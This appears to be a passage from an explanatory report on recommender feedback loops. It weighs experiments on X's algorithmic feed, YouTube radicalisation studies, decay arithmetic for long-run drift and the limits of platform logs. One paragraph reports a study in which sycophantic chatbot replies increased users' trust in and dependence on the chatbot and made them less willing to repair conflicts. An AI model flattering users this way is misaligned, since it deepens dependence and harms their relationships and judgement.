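The experiment on X also provides evidence on the second half of the loop. People whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became 0.17 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative accounts, and 0.18 more likely to follow conservative activists in particular. Gauthier and colleagues also compared these people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment with the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting all along. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more common in the feeds of those who had been moved. A chronological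 feed has no ranking algorithm, so the difference had to come from whom they followed. Only 599 people supplied their feeds after the experiment, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The algorithm's output therefore changed what people did, and what they did changed what they saw later. In the models, though, a changed opinion or taste produces the next response. People in the experiment might have followed an account because the algorithm showed it to them, and changed their minds only later or not at all. The experiment shows changes in both behavior and opinion, but not which came first.

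On YouTube, the evidence for a spiral towards the extreme is weaker. In the teaching example, the feed ran ahead of the reader by a factor g and could push her far only if g was above 1. Liu and colleagues measured how extreme the transcripts of recommended videos were and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate, as if g were below 1. They collected recommendations for each video rather than for individual viewers with long histories, so a personalised feed could behave differently.

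Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to test how long a user's past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. The accounts first copied the viewing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, the recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage took longer. Rossi and colleagues' recommender, by contrast, counts every click since the beginning and becomes ever harder to redirect. If old views stopped affecting recommendations within a few dozen videos, a user who had changed her mind could get different ones, but she would have to choose the moderate videos herself.

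With chatbots, the changed user may also alter the output by using the chatbot more. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair conflicts with others and increased their trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it. A dependent user reads more of the chatbot's replies, which can strengthen its influence even if its style stays the same.

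### Does switching the algorithm off undo its effect?

Among X users who had been on the algorithmic feed, seven weeks on the chronological feed moved the index of political views 0.02 standard deviations to the right, which is indistinguishable from zero. If views drifted back quickly once a push ended, they should have moved to the left. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal of the earlier 0.12 shift to the right looks very unlikely.

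But no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study, and they differed from the people who switched it on. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, used X more often and had chosen a non-default setting. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for the differences they could measure, but they did not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

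Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people follow. Someone who followed an activist while using the algorithm still sees that activist's posts after switching it off, so the algorithm's influence may continue. If so, the experiment doesn't measure how long an opinion lasts without content that supports it. The researchers also point out that experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether did find political effects. In 2018, for example, leaving the site reduced polarisation. This suggests that at least some views move back when the content stops, although the platform, year and measure were all different.

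The averages for the four groups give a further hint about whether the effect keeps growing.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
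| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on were much like those who had been using it all along. If the effect kept adding up at the same rate, the long-standing users should have been further to the right, unless most of them had started only recently. The pattern therefore fits an effect that soon levels off. This is only a hint, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the feeds people used before the study.

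By contrast, in the experiment on Facebook's video recommender by Kalimeris and colleagues, the gap between the two groups was still widening after three weeks, though only in what people watched and how they interacted.

### Why short experiments say little about the long run

As in the teaching example, the effect of repeated pushes can level off, add up or compound. The table compares the three cases for a push of size 1 at every step. If 1 per cent of the accumulated effect is lost at each step, the total levels off at 100.

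| Steps | 1% lost per step | Nothing lost | 1% gained per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | more than 2 million |

No opinion scale reaches 2 million, so the last process would stop at the end of the scale. After five steps, the three totals are all within 2 per cent of 5, so no feasible experiment of that length could distinguish them. One experiment on YouTube videos was that short, with five videos per person.

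A finding of "no detectable effect" is also consistent with either small or large long-run drift. Suppose a daily session moves a viewer by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 index, too little for the YouTube experiments to detect. If half of the accumulated effect fades each day, she never moves by more than 0.02. If a tenth fades, she eventually moves by 0.1, and if 1 per cent fades, by the formula she eventually moves the full length of the scale. A survey taken immediately after one session can't distinguish these cases. A second survey a few weeks later would help more than a larger sample, because it would measure how fast the effect fades.

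In the anchored model, the shift after a few videos can be a poor guide to the eventual shift. Suppose a slanted menu permanently shifts what someone watches by 12 points, and the anchor and the videos have equal weight. She eventually settles 0.06 of the scale from where she would otherwise have been. With Rossi and colleagues' fast weights, three quarters of that shift appears within four videos. With the slower weights of 0.005, the shift after four videos is only 0.002, although she ends up in the same place. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, a preliminary version of the YouTube study, that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many people, so an experiment that can detect a shift of 0.02 would need about 70 times as many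 to detect the slower shift after four videos.

A seven-week study is better than a 23-minute one for measuring drift, but a single measurement at the end still doesn't show how drift changes over time. The effect of 0.12 standard deviations on X could grow in very different ways over a year on the algorithmic feed.

| Share of the effect lost each week | Effect after 7 weeks | Effect after 52 weeks |
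|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| None | 0.12 | 0.89 |

New and long-standing users of the algorithm are similar, which counts against the last row but can't rule out the row above it. Other attitudes may change on a different timescale. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasting several weeks.

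In the conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's influence on the user faded by 58 per cent with each of the user's messages, much faster than 1 per cent per step. At that rate, a constant push would level off at only 1.7 times its first effect. But the 58 per cent rate describes how one message affects the next few within a conversation. Someone might mention a delusion less within minutes of the chatbot dropping the subject and still believe it a month later.

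### What the logs can't separate

Platform records cover years, unlike the short experiments, but they mix what a user wanted with what the system offered her.

Suppose a viewer's feed contains equal numbers of thrillers and romances, and she clicks on 60 per cent of the thrillers and 40 per cent of the romances. Thrillers then make up 60 per cent of her clicks. A year later they make up 86 per cent. Two different changes could produce this same click history. Her taste may have changed, so that she now clicks on 86 per cent of the thrillers and 14 per cent of the romances in a feed that is still evenly split. Or her taste may be unchanged, and the feed now contains 80 per cent thrillers.

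If the platform also recorded what it showed the first viewer, an analyst could compare click rates and see that she now clicks on thrillers more often when they appear. But her click rate would also rise if her taste stayed the same and the recommender got better at picking thrillers she likes.

The same difficulty affects studies of radicalisation. Liu and colleagues describe an analysis by Ribeiro and colleagues of more than 330,000 YouTube videos, in which people who commented on moderately extreme channels often went on to comment on more extreme ones. The videos may have changed these people, or people who were already becoming more extreme may have looked for stronger material. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study, automated accounts copied real users' histories and then followed the recommendations. They watched less partisan content on average than the real users did, so the users'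 own choices seem to have taken them further than the recommendations would have. However, earlier recommendations could have shaped those users' preferences.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate taste from recommendation in existing collections of ratings. They start from

observed ratings = true ratings + the recommender's contribution,

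and point out that this equation alone can't be solved, since any rating could belong to either part. They therefore assume a particular kind of recommender, which suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, and a single probability α that users accept its suggestions. They also assume that its effects stay limited.

Under these assumptions, the recommender exaggerates patterns of taste that are already in the ratings. If a pattern, such as a preference for thrillers over romances, has true strength s, its strength in the observed ratings is

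s / (1 − αs²).

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 hardly changes, while one of strength 0.5 appears as 0.67. Inverting the formula gives the true strength, but only for a given α. The ratings don't determine α, so an observed strength of 0.67 could mean a true strength of 0.5 if α is 1, or almost 0.67 if α is close to zero.

Sinha and colleagues used the method to score how strongly recommendations had affected each collection. The scores were about 0.04 to 0.05 for a collection of joke ratings, 0.27 for Netflix and 0.28 to 0.38 for MovieLens. A high score doesn't mean that users' tastes had changed, because the method treats true tastes as fixed and counts every effect of the loop as a change in the record. A viewer who had come to love thrillers because of her recommendations would look like someone whose record exaggerated an old preference.

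A platform could collect better evidence by choosing a small share of each user's recommendations at random and comparing her responses to them over the years. Improvements in the recommender wouldn't affect the choice of those items, so a lasting change in her responses would suggest that she had changed. To find out whether the feed had caused the change, the platform would also need to give a similar group of users a different feed, as in the experiment on X, and follow both groups for much longer than seven weeks.
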